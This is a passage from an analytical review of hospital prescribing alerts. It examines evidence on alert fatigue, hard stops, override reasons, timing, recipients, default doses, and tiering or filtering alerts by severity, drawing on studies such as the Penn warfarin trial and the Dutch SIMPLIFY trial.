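Bryant and colleagues counted only interaction and allergy alerts, but a doctor who sees one drug alert a day may also receive dozens of other messages. The best evidence on fatigue from these other messages comes from the University of California, Los Angeles. In *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians’ responses*, Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022) studied a single passive alert that appeared when a patient's questionnaire suggested depression. They compared physicians' responses at 55,649 visits with the number of non-drug alerts the physician had seen in the previous 90 days.

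| Alerts seen in the previous 90 days | Adjusted chance that the physician responded to the depression alert |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 125 | 39% |
| 125 to 333 | 42% |
| 334 to 720 | 32% |
| More than 720 | 20% |

Physicians in the group with the most alerts saw more than eight a day, and their odds of responding were 62% lower than those of the group with the fewest. Response was slightly higher in the second-lowest group than in the lowest, so there was no sign of harm at low alert volumes. Other alerts during the same visit also reduced response, but only among physicians in the two middle groups. Murad and colleagues suggest that physicians with the fewest recent alerts could cope with several at once, and that those with the most had already stopped responding.

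The timing supports this account. Physicians responded to between 50% and 60% of the depression alerts until June 2019, when the number of competing alerts per visit rose from 0.6 to 1.2. The response rate then fell gradually over many months, starting before a major software upgrade and the pandemic. The association also held in a model that removes fixed differences between physicians, so it does not simply reflect the habits of physicians who see many alerts.

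The study can't rule out that physicians were tiring of the depression alert itself. As time went on, they saw more alerts and became more familiar with this one, and the published model does not adjust for the date. A "response" also only meant clicking on something in the alert. Psychiatrists did so at about 8% of visits, compared with 35% for internists, though psychiatrists presumably don't neglect depression. Physicians were more likely to respond when the patient's depression score was higher, so they were still exercising some judgement.

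It is uncertain whether this kind of fatigue spreads to drug alerts. In Ancker and colleagues' data, clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders (rate ratio 1.91), and those who received more reminders accepted somewhat more drug alerts (1.49). The researchers suspect that a hidden difference between patients, such as the number of drugs they take, explains these results. Even so, one would expect the opposite if every alert drew on the same limited supply of attention.

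### What junior doctors describe

Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospital sites for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026). All were affected to some extent, but none was fatigued by every alert. The researchers describe fatigue as a continuum that varies with the type of alert, the time of day, the doctor's mood and the pressure of work.

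The doctors described three experiences. Sometimes they did not notice an alert, and one called alerts "part of the furniture". Sometimes they recognised an alert from its title or layout and dismissed it without reading the rest. Sometimes an alert took so much effort to understand that it wore them out. Only the last experience consistently felt like fatigue. Many doctors thought of quick recognition as efficient, even though it could lead them to miss a serious warning. A survey of whether doctors felt fatigued could therefore miss much of the problem, and long response times in a log could be mistaken for careful reading when the doctor was struggling to understand the alert.

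The doctors minded the number of alerts only when the alerts were repetitive or irrelevant, or came several at a time. They also counted pagers, emails, WhatsApp messages, phone calls and colleagues' requests towards the same burden, and often gave the software's alerts low priority because a machine had sent them. This helps explain how a physician with one or two drug alerts a day could be overloaded.

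Some overrides had other causes. Junior doctors often looked to their peers for how to respond to alerts, and seeing colleagues dismiss them reinforced the idea that alerts were a nuisance. When a senior doctor had chosen the drug, the junior often entered the order regardless of the alert. One explained, "someone's told you to chart that med, so you just do it". In those cases the doctor who saw the alert had not really made the decision, and reducing or improving the alerts would not change that.

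These are the recollections of a small group of volunteers, and Newton and colleagues did not compare them with what the doctors did on screen. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* reports similar interviews at Brigham and Women's Hospital, in which clinicians distinguished helpful alerts from unhelpful ones and were willing to tolerate false positives for more serious risks. That sounds more like judgement than fatigue, although people tend to describe their own decisions as considered.

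### Fewer alerts, less work or better alerts

If desensitisation is the problem, a hospital should retire old alerts or change how they look, though the benefit may not last. One of the Australian doctors said that people stop noticing an alert that appears 20 times in a day, whatever its colour. Others said that making a mistake themselves had made them more careful, but only for a while.

If doctors override alerts because they are overloaded, the remedy is fewer alerts at once or less other work. Cutting drug alerts will do little for a doctor who sees one a day but is paged constantly. In that case the hospital would do better to reduce the other interruptions or add staff, which costs far more than changing a software setting.

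If clinicians are mostly right to override alerts, the alerts need to change rather than the clinicians, and the software has to use more of what the clinician already knows about the patient. Ray and colleagues warn that making alerts more selective when fatigue is not the cause of overrides could let dangerous orders through. They suggest making the severity of an alert clearer when clinicians underrate that type of alert.

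When a hospital removes the alerts that clinicians override most often, the acceptance rate rises whether or not the clinicians had been fatigued. In one study that Bittmann and colleagues reviewed, acceptance of drug interaction alerts rose from 2.1% to 3.9% after a hospital suppressed those of intermediate severity. To find out whether the change relieved fatigue, the hospital would have to compare how clinicians responded to the same serious alerts before and after it.

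Most overrides of allergy and duplicate-drug alerts probably reflect sound judgement, since reviewers nearly always agree with the decision to override. Sound judgement can't explain most overrides of the high-priority interaction alerts that Edrees and colleagues studied, because more than half of those overrides were wrong. Overload is a better-supported explanation for wrong overrides than desensitisation, but most of the evidence is correlational and much of it concerns reminders.

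A hospital can act on repeated alerts before it knows which of the three explanations is right, because repeats are a burden under all of them. In Ancker's study, they made up almost a third of the drug alerts that the typical clinician received. If the software had silenced an alert for the rest of the year once a clinician overrode it for a patient, about one acceptance would have been lost per 1,000 repeats. The software could still show the alert if the dose or a relevant test result changed.

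## Interruption, hard stops and silent display

A hospital can change how an alert reaches people without touching the rule that triggers it. Terms such as "interruptive" and "hard stop" suggest a single scale from gentle to strict, but designers make at least four separate choices:

| Choice | Some of the options |
|---|---|
| Whether work halts | An icon beside the order, or a box that blocks the screen |
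| What it takes to proceed | Nothing, a click, a reason, a password, a talk with a colleague, a senior's approval |
| When the alert appears | On opening the patient's record, choosing the drug or signing the order, or later in a batch |
| Who receives it | The person entering the order, the doctor who chose the drug, a nurse, a pharmacist |

An alert that blocks a doctor's screen may take only one click to dismiss, while one that appears silently on a pharmacist's list can lead to a phone call that is hard to ignore.

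Researchers don't agree on what counts as a hard stop. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses the term for any alert that the prescriber must respond to before moving on, which would include a box that a doctor can dismiss alone by picking a reason. *What behaviour change techniques have been used to improve adherence*, a review of attempts to improve the ordering of back scans, describes a soft stop that requires extra details, a medium stop that requires a conversation with a peer, and a hard stop that requires a consultant's sign-off or blocks the scan unless the patient has warning signs. A finding about hard stops in one paper may therefore not apply to those in another.

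### Whether anyone sees a silent alert

A passive alert barely disrupts the clinician's work but may go unnoticed. Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, compared passive and interruptive alerts in a randomised trial at Vanderbilt University Medical Center's neurology clinics. A statistical model estimated each patient's risk of attempting suicide, and the software alerted clinicians at 596 visits where the risk was at least 2%. At about half of these visits, the alert popped up on the screen. At the rest, the patient's summary panel showed the words "elevated suicide risk score", and hovering over them opened the same alert box.

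Clinicians decided to assess the patient at 42% of visits with the pop-up and 4% of visits with the silent version. The box was identical in both groups, so the interruption must account for nearly all of the difference. But recording that decision took only a click, and clinicians documented an assessment after 52% of these decisions in the pop-up group and 92% (11 of 12) in the silent group, or 22% and 4% of all visits. The pop-up prompted many clicks with no recorded follow-through, much like "will monitor", but still produced about six times as many documented assessments. Clinicians in the same clinics had documented an assessment at 8% of comparable visits a year earlier, so the silent version may have achieved nothing.

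The trial is a good test of whether people notice an alert but a weaker test of whether they accept criticism, because this alert was a reminder and the clinician had not yet decided anything. The evidence on silent display of prescribing alerts is limited. In *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, all four studies of passive alerts found better prescribing, but none was a randomised trial, and 88% of the non-randomised studies of interruptive alerts were also favourable.

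An interruption usually takes only a few seconds. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* compares a period when an alert about sinus infections ran without being shown to prescribers with one when it interrupted them. The share of patients who received the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30%, and the median time to acknowledge the alert was seven seconds. At that rate, its 3,037 appearances took about six hours. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a health system where 53,106 interruptive alerts a month took about 71 hours, or roughly five seconds each.

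These seconds probably matter less than the break in concentration, because a doctor who was working out a dose has to find their place again afterwards. In one study of nurses giving drugs, interruptions raised the chance of procedural failures and clinical errors by more than 12%, although many of those interruptions presumably came from people rather than software. Frequent interruptions may also make clinicians less responsive to other alerts, as the depression study in Los Angeles suggested.

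*Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found that clinicians saved no time by postponing an interruptive alert instead of completing it, partly because the alert came back. The researchers still advised against switching the alert off, because clinicians responded much more to interruptive alerts than to silent ones.

Clinicians at Brigham and Women's Hospital wanted the degree of interruption to match the danger, and one was happy to be made to respond before moving on if the risk was high. Giving each severity level its own form of alert follows the same reasoning.

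### A near-hard stop on two drugs

*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the most instructive test of a stricter alert, a randomised trial at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals. The trial concerned warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which makes bleeding much more likely in patients who take warfarin. Brian Strom called this "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system.

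If a clinician ordered one of the drugs for a patient on the other, a window blocked the order with a warning that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need". The clinician could lift the block by phoning the pharmacy, or by entering in the window that the antibiotic was to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly threatens people with weak immune systems. Penn Medicine calls this a "nearly hard stop" because the clinician can lift it, but only in a deliberately inconvenient way.

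The investigators randomly assigned nearly 2,000 resident physicians and nurse practitioners to this alert or to the hospitals' usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk. They counted a response as desired if the clinician did not re-order the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians in the alert group gave the desired response to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%). In the control group, the software recorded when an alert would have appeared, and clinicians gave the desired response in 20 of 148 cases (13.5%). After adjustment, the odds of re-ordering were 88% lower with the alert (odds ratio 0.12, 95% confidence interval 0.045 to 0.33).

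By the usual measure of an alert's success, this was an outstanding result. But every month the investigators also looked for patients who had gone without a drug they needed because of the alert, and they found four:

- One patient waited three days for the antibiotic.
- One critically ill patient did not receive the antibiotic as protection against infection.
- Two patients went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days.

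The investigators found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the university's ethics board still ended the trial after six of its planned seven months. The board had originally objected to the trial because it was sure the alert would work and so thought it unethical to leave the control group without it.

The 194 alerts concerned only 52 patients, so about one in 13 had treatment delayed or left out. That could be justified if the alert prevented several serious bleeds, but the trial can't show whether it did, because the investigators did not review the records of patients who received both drugs to see how many bled. Compliance rose fourfold, but Strom and Schinnar themselves say it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

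A mistaken block is also more dangerous than a mistaken warning. Overriding an irrelevant warning takes a clinician a few seconds, but a patient whose order is wrongly blocked goes without treatment until someone notices. Clinicians ordering warfarin read in the window that they had to stop the antibiotic before the order would go through. A busy resident could easily have closed the window and forgotten to return to the order.

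The 57% probably overstates the alert's benefit. A pharmacist may take longer than ten minutes to phone, so the ten-minute measure could miss much of what the usual practice achieved. A clinician who was blocked but got the drug through the pharmacy an hour later would also count as having complied. Clinicians re-ordered the drug within ten minutes after 83 of the 194 alerts. They used the pneumonia exemption for only seven, so most of the others presumably phoned the pharmacy or entered the order again and were blocked again. Repeated attempts would explain why just 55 clinicians triggered 194 alerts.

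The desired response was most common in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the two groups still differed at the end. Fatigue with this particular alert is unlikely to have caused the decline, because about 94% of the clinicians in the alert group never triggered it. Colleagues may have told each other how to get around it.

After the trial, the hospitals went back to relying on the pharmacist's phone call. About 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason.

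Clinicians may tolerate hard stops only while they are rare. In a systematic review quoted by TechTarget, two studies reported that clinicians accepted hard stops well, and one attributed this to how rarely they appeared. A hospital that made every major drug interaction a hard stop would lose that advantage and would probably delay treatment for far more than four patients.

### Whether a required reason makes people think

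Requiring a reason is a milder way to make overriding harder. It is meant to make clinicians pause to think and leave a record that others can check. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined this requirement at two Saudi hospitals. Whenever physicians overrode an alert, they had to pick a reason from a menu, and the software then prompted them to type an explanation.

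At least 81% of 4.2 million override records contained no clinical reason. In 43%, the reason was "Physician Approved Override", which only restates that a physician overrode the alert, and in another 38% it was "No Overridden Reason Selected". Physicians typed something in 0.3% of cases, and about two-thirds of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

Reviewers still judged 79% of a sample of 307 overrides appropriate. Many of the alerts also gave physicians nothing to explain. Nearly 80% were about duplicate drugs, and the software could raise several of these for a single dose of warfarin made up of tablets of different strengths.

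Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng's review of 39 studies, *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (2019), found that requiring clinicians to give a reason for overriding an alert did not appear to make them more likely to accept alerts, either. A more useful test would be whether the requirement reduces wrong overrides, which acceptance rates cannot show.

Typed comments can still help the people who maintain the alerts. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 59.6% of the time, mostly with a promise to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. They also typed 98 comments, some explaining that another physician was responsible for the problem, that the patient could not tolerate the drug, or that the alert disrupted their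 work. In the primary care practices that Slight and colleagues studied, clinicians explained only 18 of 496 overrides in typed comments, six of which mentioned that another clinician had recommended the drug. A hospital can learn from a few such comments without requiring everyone to write one.

A specific override reason might work better than a general menu of reasons. The pneumonia exemption in Pennsylvania was a specific claim that a pharmacist could check against the patient's record. Clinicians rarely used it, even though a false claim would have been the quickest way past the block. But some may not have noticed the exemption, because the alert's main text mentioned only the pharmacy.

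### When the alert appears

Clinicians can easily dismiss an alert that arrives before they have thought about the problem, and acting on one that arrives after they have decided means redoing work. *Addressing Alert Fatigue by Replacing a Burdensome Interruptive Alert* describes an alert that came too early at the University of Rochester Medical Center, a health system in New York State. Early in the pandemic, its hospitals introduced a red pop-up telling staff to order infection precautions for patients with possible COVID symptoms. It appeared as soon as someone opened the patient's chart. By 2022 it was the system's most frequent interruptive alert, yet staff ordered the precautions for only 23% of admitted patients with symptoms. The informatics team then changed the alert in three steps.

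| Change | COVID alerts per week | Admitted patients with symptoms who had precautions ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Original alert | 8,206 | 23% |
| New button, "Not on Care Team" (October 2022) | Rose | 23% |
| Two symptoms needed instead of one (February 2023) | Fell | 14% |
| Pop-up replaced by an addition to the COVID test order, except in outpatient clinics (March 2023) | 1,449 | 61% |

The new button probably made things worse because it only dismissed the alert, which came back when the user reopened the chart. Requiring two symptoms reduced the number of alerts, but fewer patients had precautions ordered. The last change reduced alerts and improved the ordering of precautions. When a clinician ordered a COVID test and marked the patient as having symptoms, the software added the precautions to the same order unless they were already in place. Clinicians had been ordering precautions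 an average of about 20 minutes after the test, and after the change they ordered them about a minute before it.

The team describes the new version as passive, but I doubt that silence explains its success.

The change also meant that the order for precautions appeared when the clinician was already dealing with possible COVID. It went to the person ordering the test instead of anyone who opened the chart, and the software filled it in instead of prompting the clinician to place one. A silent icon with the old message might have done as badly as the one at Vanderbilt. The study also had no control group, and the team acknowledges that vaccination and the spread of the virus could have affected the results. Even after the change, 39% of the patients with symptoms had no precautions ordered.

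It is often hard to find a better time to show an alert. A clinical leader at Brigham described an alert that appears as a doctor discharges a patient, about a critical test result from five days earlier. That is too late, but the earlier moments are already crowded with other messages. Clinicians there suggested showing alerts in the afternoon, when they write their notes, or in batches they could clear together. Either would suit a reminder about an overdue test, but a warning about ibuprofen and warfarin has to appear before the patient takes the tablets.

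### Who receives the alert

The Australian junior doctors pointed out that the person at the keyboard may not be the one who made the decision. Other alerts are about tasks that don't need a doctor. One clinician at Brigham complained of having to order antiseptic wipes for patients with a central line (a tube into a large vein), which a nurse could do.

Hussain and colleagues found that changing the recipient was the only common alternative design that seemed to increase acceptance. They compared 22 studies that checked patients' records for changes to the prescription, and left out hard stops because these restrict what a prescriber can do. On average, prescribers accepted 38.7% of the advice from pop-ups and 61.6% of advice that reached them in other ways (p = 0.026). Only seven studies tested other ways. Four sent alerts to pharmacists, who then advised the prescriber, two used fax or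 post, and one let prescribers start the check themselves. Sorting alerts by risk and adding shortcuts for common corrections made no apparent difference.

Hussain and colleagues suggest that pharmacists are more polite than pop-ups, that doctors are used to consulting them about drugs, and that pharmacists filter out irrelevant alerts. The filtering is probably very important, given how many alerts the Erlangen pharmacists discarded before speaking to a physician. But filtering, like deleting irrelevant alerts, raises the acceptance rate even if it corrects no more errors.

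The comparison is also weak because the studies covered different hospitals and different kinds of alert. The alerts sent to pharmacists concerned matters such as antibiotic choice and dosing in kidney disease, on which doctors may welcome advice anyway.

Sending alerts to pharmacists instead of prescribers also shifts much of the burden of reading irrelevant ones. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites research in which hospital pharmacists found some alerts invalid or irrelevant and had trouble identifying the most important ones. Pharmacists have more relevant training and are not in the middle of writing an order, but reviewing alerts takes their time, and a warning that waits in their queue may come too late for an urgent drug.

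### Defaults instead of alerts

Software can also prevent some errors before there is anything to criticise, by filling in a safe value or listing the safest option first. In *Immediate reductions, uncertain durability*, Wang (2026) studied two defaults over 46 months in the outpatient departments of a large Chinese hospital. One filled in a conservative low dose. The other reordered the menu of routes, such as by mouth or by injection, to put those recommended in the drug's package insert first. Route errors fell immediately by 46.3% (95% confidence interval 21% to 63.5%), and dose errors by 39.3% (12% to 58.1%).

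It is unclear how long the improvement lasts. After the change, route errors rose by about 2.5% a month and dose errors by 0.9%. If route errors kept rising at that rate, they would return to their old level in about two years. Wang's estimates also imply that route errors had been falling by roughly 2.6% a month before the change. If that decline had continued, route errors would have been just as low after about a year without the new menu. But the worsening of the trend was no longer statistically significant after Wang adjusted for the seasons, and the study had no comparison group. Wang recommends that hospitals reassess their defaults regularly.

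Doctors who leave a low default dose in place may also undertreat some patients. The study's error counts would not include these cases, because a dose can be within the recommended range and still be too low for a particular patient.

Defaults also cause errors. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority, a state agency, identified 324 reported events involving default values in health-record software. Relias Media's *Default values in electronic health records pose patient safety and liability risks* lists 200 cases of a drug given at the wrong time and 71 of a wrong dose. According to HealthExec's *Penn. Patient Safety Authority explores “default value” EHR errors*, the most frequently reported cause was that someone had failed to change the default. Nobody knows how many errors the same defaults prevented, so these reports can't show whether the defaults did more harm than good.

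A default steers the decision as a recommending system does, because the software proposes a dose before the clinician has chosen one. The clinician then has to catch the software's mistakes, usually without any warning that there is something to check. Accepting a bad default also leaves no override in the log, so a hospital that replaced its alerts with defaults would see its override rate fall whether or not its prescribing had become safer.

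## Sorting alerts by severity and tailoring them to the patient

Most hospitals want strong alerts for serious dangers and few or none for the rest. *Tiering* changes an alert's form according to its severity, from a silent note to a hard stop. *Filtering* switches low-value alerts off for everyone. *Tailoring* uses the patient's data, the ward or the prescriber's record to decide whether an alert should appear. Applied to the order for ibuprofen in a patient on warfarin, they might work like this:

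| Method | What the hospital changes | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiering | The form of the alert | This pair gets a box that blocks the screen, and milder pairs get an icon | The severity label is wrong |
| Filtering | Whether the alert exists | The hospital switches off every pair labelled "moderate" and keeps this one | A "moderate" pair harms an unusually frail patient |
| Tailoring | Which orders trigger it | No alert if the patient takes a stomach-protecting drug and has regular clotting tests | The record is missing a drug or a test |

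The methods overlap. For example, an intensive-care unit that switches off alerts about dangers its monitors would detect anyway is both filtering the list and tailoring it to the ward.

### Two hospitals, one with tiers

*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) is the best-known evidence for tiering. It compared two US academic hospitals that used the same interaction-checking service. One displayed alerts differently depending on their severity and made the most severe ones hard stops, while the other did not distinguish alerts by severity.

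| | Tiered hospital | Untiered hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts, February 2004 to February 2005 | 31,876 | 39,474 |
| Share of all alerts accepted | 29% | 10% |
| Share of the most severe accepted | 100% | 34% |
| Share of the moderately severe accepted | 29% | 10% |

The 100% acceptance rate mostly reflects the software's design. Clinicians could not dismiss those alerts, so their acceptance doesn't show that they agreed with them, and the near-hard stop in Pennsylvania showed that patients can lose treatment they need when everyone complies. The moderately severe alerts are a better test because clinicians could presumably still override them. For those alerts, the tiered hospital's acceptance rate was almost three times the other hospital's.

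It is hard to say how much of that difference tiering caused. The two hospitals had different doctors and order-entry systems, and Paterno and colleagues compared them over the same year instead of following one hospital before and after a change. They also measured compliance, which can rise even if clinicians get no better at choosing which alerts to heed.

Clinicians at the untiered hospital accepted 34% of the most severe alerts and 10% of the moderate ones, even though the software presented both the same way. At least some of them must have been reading the alerts or recognising the drug pairs. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* contrasts Paterno's result with a study of electronic prescribing in which clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than moderate or low ones.

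### What the bottom tier achieves

*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a much larger and more recent study, shows what happens at each level of a tiered system. It covers a year of outpatient and emergency prescriptions at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. The software flagged 123,914 prescriptions in 2024, just under 5% of the total, and sorted them into three levels. Tang and colleagues counted a prescription as intercepted if it was not issued after the review.

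| Level | What the physician has to do | Flagged | Intercepted | Share intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 517 | 0.99% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or write a reason | 68,341 | 37,039 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 3,321 | 96.9% |

The last column does not isolate the effect of making an alert stricter, because the levels contained different errors. Most alerts about doses and quantities were warnings, while the hospital had downgraded alerts about inappropriate indications, where the drug does not suit the condition on record, to reminders. Physicians may have cared less about inappropriate indications at any alert level. A fair test would show the same alert at different levels to different physicians.

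One drug, the nasal spray mometasone, also distorts the figures. Children aged three to eleven should get one spray in each nostril, and adults two. The hospital's order form filled in "2" by default, meaning two sprays per nostril. The checking software interpreted this as the total for both nostrils, which is the right dose for a child, so it did not flag the overdoses. In April 2024 pharmacists noticed the mismatch and rewrote the rule. The software had been flagging two to four of these prescriptions a month, and in May it flagged 3,022.

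Over the year, 85% of the flagged mometasone prescriptions were not issued, and these made up 37% of all the prescriptions the system intercepted. Physicians had little reason to keep a dose that the order form had filled in by default. If all the mometasone alerts were warnings, the interception rate for the other warnings was about 43%. Changing the default dose for children would presumably have prevented most of these errors without any alert.

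Physicians could usually get past the system by writing a reason. They gave reasons for 25,844 prescriptions, and 97% of those were issued. A pharmacist could challenge the reason, but only if one was online, and the software issued the prescription if the pharmacist did not respond within 30 seconds. Pharmacists reviewed only 1,384 prescriptions. They disapproved of 220, and physicians rejected their decision 60 times.

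The reminders seem to have had almost no effect. Even the 517 interceptions include some prescriptions that physicians would have changed anyway. But a physician who read a reminder and arranged a follow-up visit, or prescribed differently next time, would not appear in the count.

The reminders also took little time to read. If each took three seconds, the year's total was about 43 hours, or five minutes per intercepted prescription, which would be time well spent if the reminders had caused the interceptions and the errors were serious. The greater harm may be to other alerts, because 52,146 messages that require no action get people used to ignoring messages. A hospital that only wants to know how often a rule would fire can run it without showing anyone the alerts.

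Tang and colleagues report that the share of rational prescriptions rose from 95.2% to 96.8% when they excluded the intercepted ones. But the software's rules define "rational", and the study did not follow patients, so the value of the gain depends on the quality of the rules.

### Switching off a whole severity level

In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore took the simplest approach to filtering: it stopped showing interaction alerts of intermediate severity and kept the severe ones. As mentioned earlier, acceptance of interaction alerts then rose from 2.1% to 3.9%. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after, in enough detail to examine whether clinicians became more attentive.

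Clinicians probably did not change how they responded to alerts. Among orders that raised a single alert, interaction alerts fell from 19,217 to 4,461, and the number that clinicians accepted fell from 398 to 175. If clinicians had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and 1.5% of intermediate ones, the hospital would have recorded exactly these numbers. The researchers could not separate severe from intermediate alerts in the earlier period, and they acknowledge that severe alerts alone might have shown no difference.

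The hospital had also hoped that clinicians would pay more attention to its other alerts, but acceptance of duplicate-drug alerts stayed at 7.7%, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%.

This is evidence against the idea that attention recovers quickly once alerts are cut, but it doesn't test a quiet system, because 16% of orders still raised at least one alert after the change, down from 25.6%. Duplicate alerts now made up 77% of the single alerts, partly because the rule made no exception for drugs that doctors often order more than once a day. Interaction, allergy and duplicate alerts all appeared in the same box, in the same font and colour, so a clinician who had learned to click "Override" there had little reason to stop.

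With filtering, clinicians also accepted 223 fewer interaction alerts in five months, and some of those lost acceptances may have protected a patient. If every one of them would have corrected a real error, and 5% of such errors cause harm (the figure used earlier), the hospital failed to prevent about 11 harms. The true number is probably much lower, because clinicians also accept alerts that don't matter.

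### Nine Dutch intensive-care units

The strongest trial of a filtered list is SIMPLIFY, which ran in nine Dutch intensive-care units in 2018 and 2019. The Dutch national database of drug interactions originated in outpatient care. Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues (2019) explain why the database suits intensive care badly in the trial's protocol, *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring*. Intensive-care patients are more vulnerable to interactions because they take many drugs and their kidneys and livers often work poorly. But staff monitor them continuously, so some combinations that would be too risky at home are acceptable.

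A panel of intensive-care doctors and hospital pharmacists therefore reviewed the common drug interactions. The panel was to keep an alert if the combination required monitoring beyond the unit's routine, or if doctors should always avoid it. Bakker's thesis on the project, *Potential drug-drug interactions in the intensive care* (2023), reports that the panel judged 40% of the interactions it assessed not relevant in intensive care.

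The trial had a *stepped-wedge* design, in which the units switched to the new alerts one at a time, in random order, until all nine had them. Each unit could be compared with itself before the switch, and also with the units still waiting, which showed what would have happened without the change. Bakker and colleagues chose this design partly because they thought it unethical to take alerts away from doctors who were used to them.

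The trial included 9,887 patients. Those treated before their unit switched received an average of 35.6 high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations, and those treated afterwards received 26.2, about 26% fewer. After adjustment for differences between the units and their patients, the reduction was 12% (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%), less than the 20% anticipated in the protocol.

This is good evidence that the new alerts reduced dangerous prescribing, but much weaker evidence for filtering, because only five of the nine units had interaction alerts beforehand. In those five, the change removed alerts that the panel considered irrelevant. The other four went from no interaction alerts to a short list of good ones. The 12% therefore combines the effect of removing irrelevant alerts with the effect of introducing alerts.

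The two effects could be very different. If filtering achieved nothing in the five units, and all nine counted equally, a fall of 27% in the other four would produce the overall 12%. A fall of that size is plausible, since a review that Bakker and colleagues cite found that computer-based interventions had reduced interactions by between 15% and 29%. Separate results for the two groups of units would show whether the effects differed, but the protocol provided only for considering earlier use of the alerts as a variable to adjust for. Such an adjustment allows for the five units starting from a different level but does not estimate what filtering did there.

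Each unit in the trial also received training when the new alerts arrived, as well as reports comparing its use of interacting drugs with that of the other units. Either could have changed prescribing. Filtering was only partial in the five units with older software, which kept their duplicate-drug alerts and any interaction alerts that the panel had not assessed. That would tend to hide a benefit from showing fewer alerts.

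The main outcome was the number of high-risk combinations patients received, not the number of injuries. Bakker also reports better patient monitoring and shorter stays in intensive care after the change. The better monitoring is encouraging because doctors often have to give two interacting drugs anyway, and the sensible response to the alert is then to watch the patient more closely.

Even if filtering did nothing for doctors' attention, the trial supports the conclusion that a hospital installing interaction alerts for the first time can expect some benefit from starting with a short list chosen for the ward.

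### A rare alert for a particular patient

Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles built an alert that appeared only once or twice a year, for exactly the right patients. If irrelevance and volume were the whole problem with alerts, this one should have worked well. It concerned antipsychotic drugs, which doctors often prescribe to calm agitation in people with dementia, although the drugs raise their risk of falls, strokes and death.

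The protocol, by Mafi, Walling and colleagues (2022), in *A pragmatic parallel arm randomized-controlled trial*, describes careful tailoring:

- The patient had to be on the health system's dementia register. Doctors on the team checked 30 patients from the register and agreed with the diagnosis for 29.
- Patients with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or Parkinson's disease did not trigger the alert, because an antipsychotic may be the right drug for them.
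- The alert appeared only for a new prescription, and not if the patient had received an antipsychotic in the past year.

The alert warned that these drugs increase the risk of death and offered a handout for caregivers on managing difficult behaviour without drugs. Cancelling the order took one extra click and keeping it took two. If the doctor went ahead, the software filled in the lowest dose and a 30-day supply. For quetiapine, a common antipsychotic, the usual default had been 360 days including refills. The doctor could raise the amount again. Mafi and colleagues decided against blocking the order outright because that might endanger caregivers or others in the home.

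According to UCLA Health's *Can digital alerts curb antipsychotic prescribing in dementia care?*, the alert did not significantly reduce antipsychotic prescribing overall, but it had more effect on doctors who usually prescribed more of these drugs. Emergency visits, hospital admissions, deaths and prescriptions of other sedatives did not increase. Doctors rarely used the handout. Catherine Sarkisian, who led the study, concluded that broad alerts may be "too blunt an instrument".

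The trial was small, with 146 clinicians and 139 patients over 19 months, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The finding about heavy prescribers also needs confirming in a larger trial, but it is plausible. A doctor who starts one patient with dementia on an antipsychotic in a year has probably run out of other options, while a doctor who does it often is more likely to have written some prescriptions that could have been avoided.

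Still, the overall result is a problem for the view that relevance is enough. Fatigue with this alert can't explain it, because Mafi and colleagues expected more than three-quarters of the doctors to see it only once or twice in a year. The alert also concerned new prescriptions, which clinicians at Sanford Health were far more willing to give up than existing ones. What it lacked was an easy alternative. The Sanford alert offered a similar painkiller, whereas this one offered a leaflet to a doctor whose patient's family needed help that day. (Doctors may also have been tired of other alerts.)

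Hebrew SeniorLife's *Study Finds Simple EHR Alerts Help Doctors Safely Reduce Risky Medications* describes a trial with a better result, in which reminders in the electronic record helped primary care doctors stop or taper potentially harmful drugs in older adults. The contrast suggests that the decision an alert is about matters as much as how precisely the software picks the patient.

Sarkisian suggests aiming alerts only at the heavier prescribers. Some evidence from outside order-entry software supports this. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, sent warning letters to doctors who prescribed unusually large amounts of quetiapine. Columbia Mailman School reports a significant and lasting reduction in prescribing to patients with dementia, with no sign of harm to their health. But doctors learn from such a letter that someone is watching their prescribing, which they usually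 don't learn from a pop-up.

Targeting by prescriber can also interrupt the doctor who knows most about the drug. A specialist may prescribe it often because other doctors refer their hardest cases to them. Comparing doctors with others who treat similar patients would help, if the hospital has enough such doctors.

### Disagreement about what is severe

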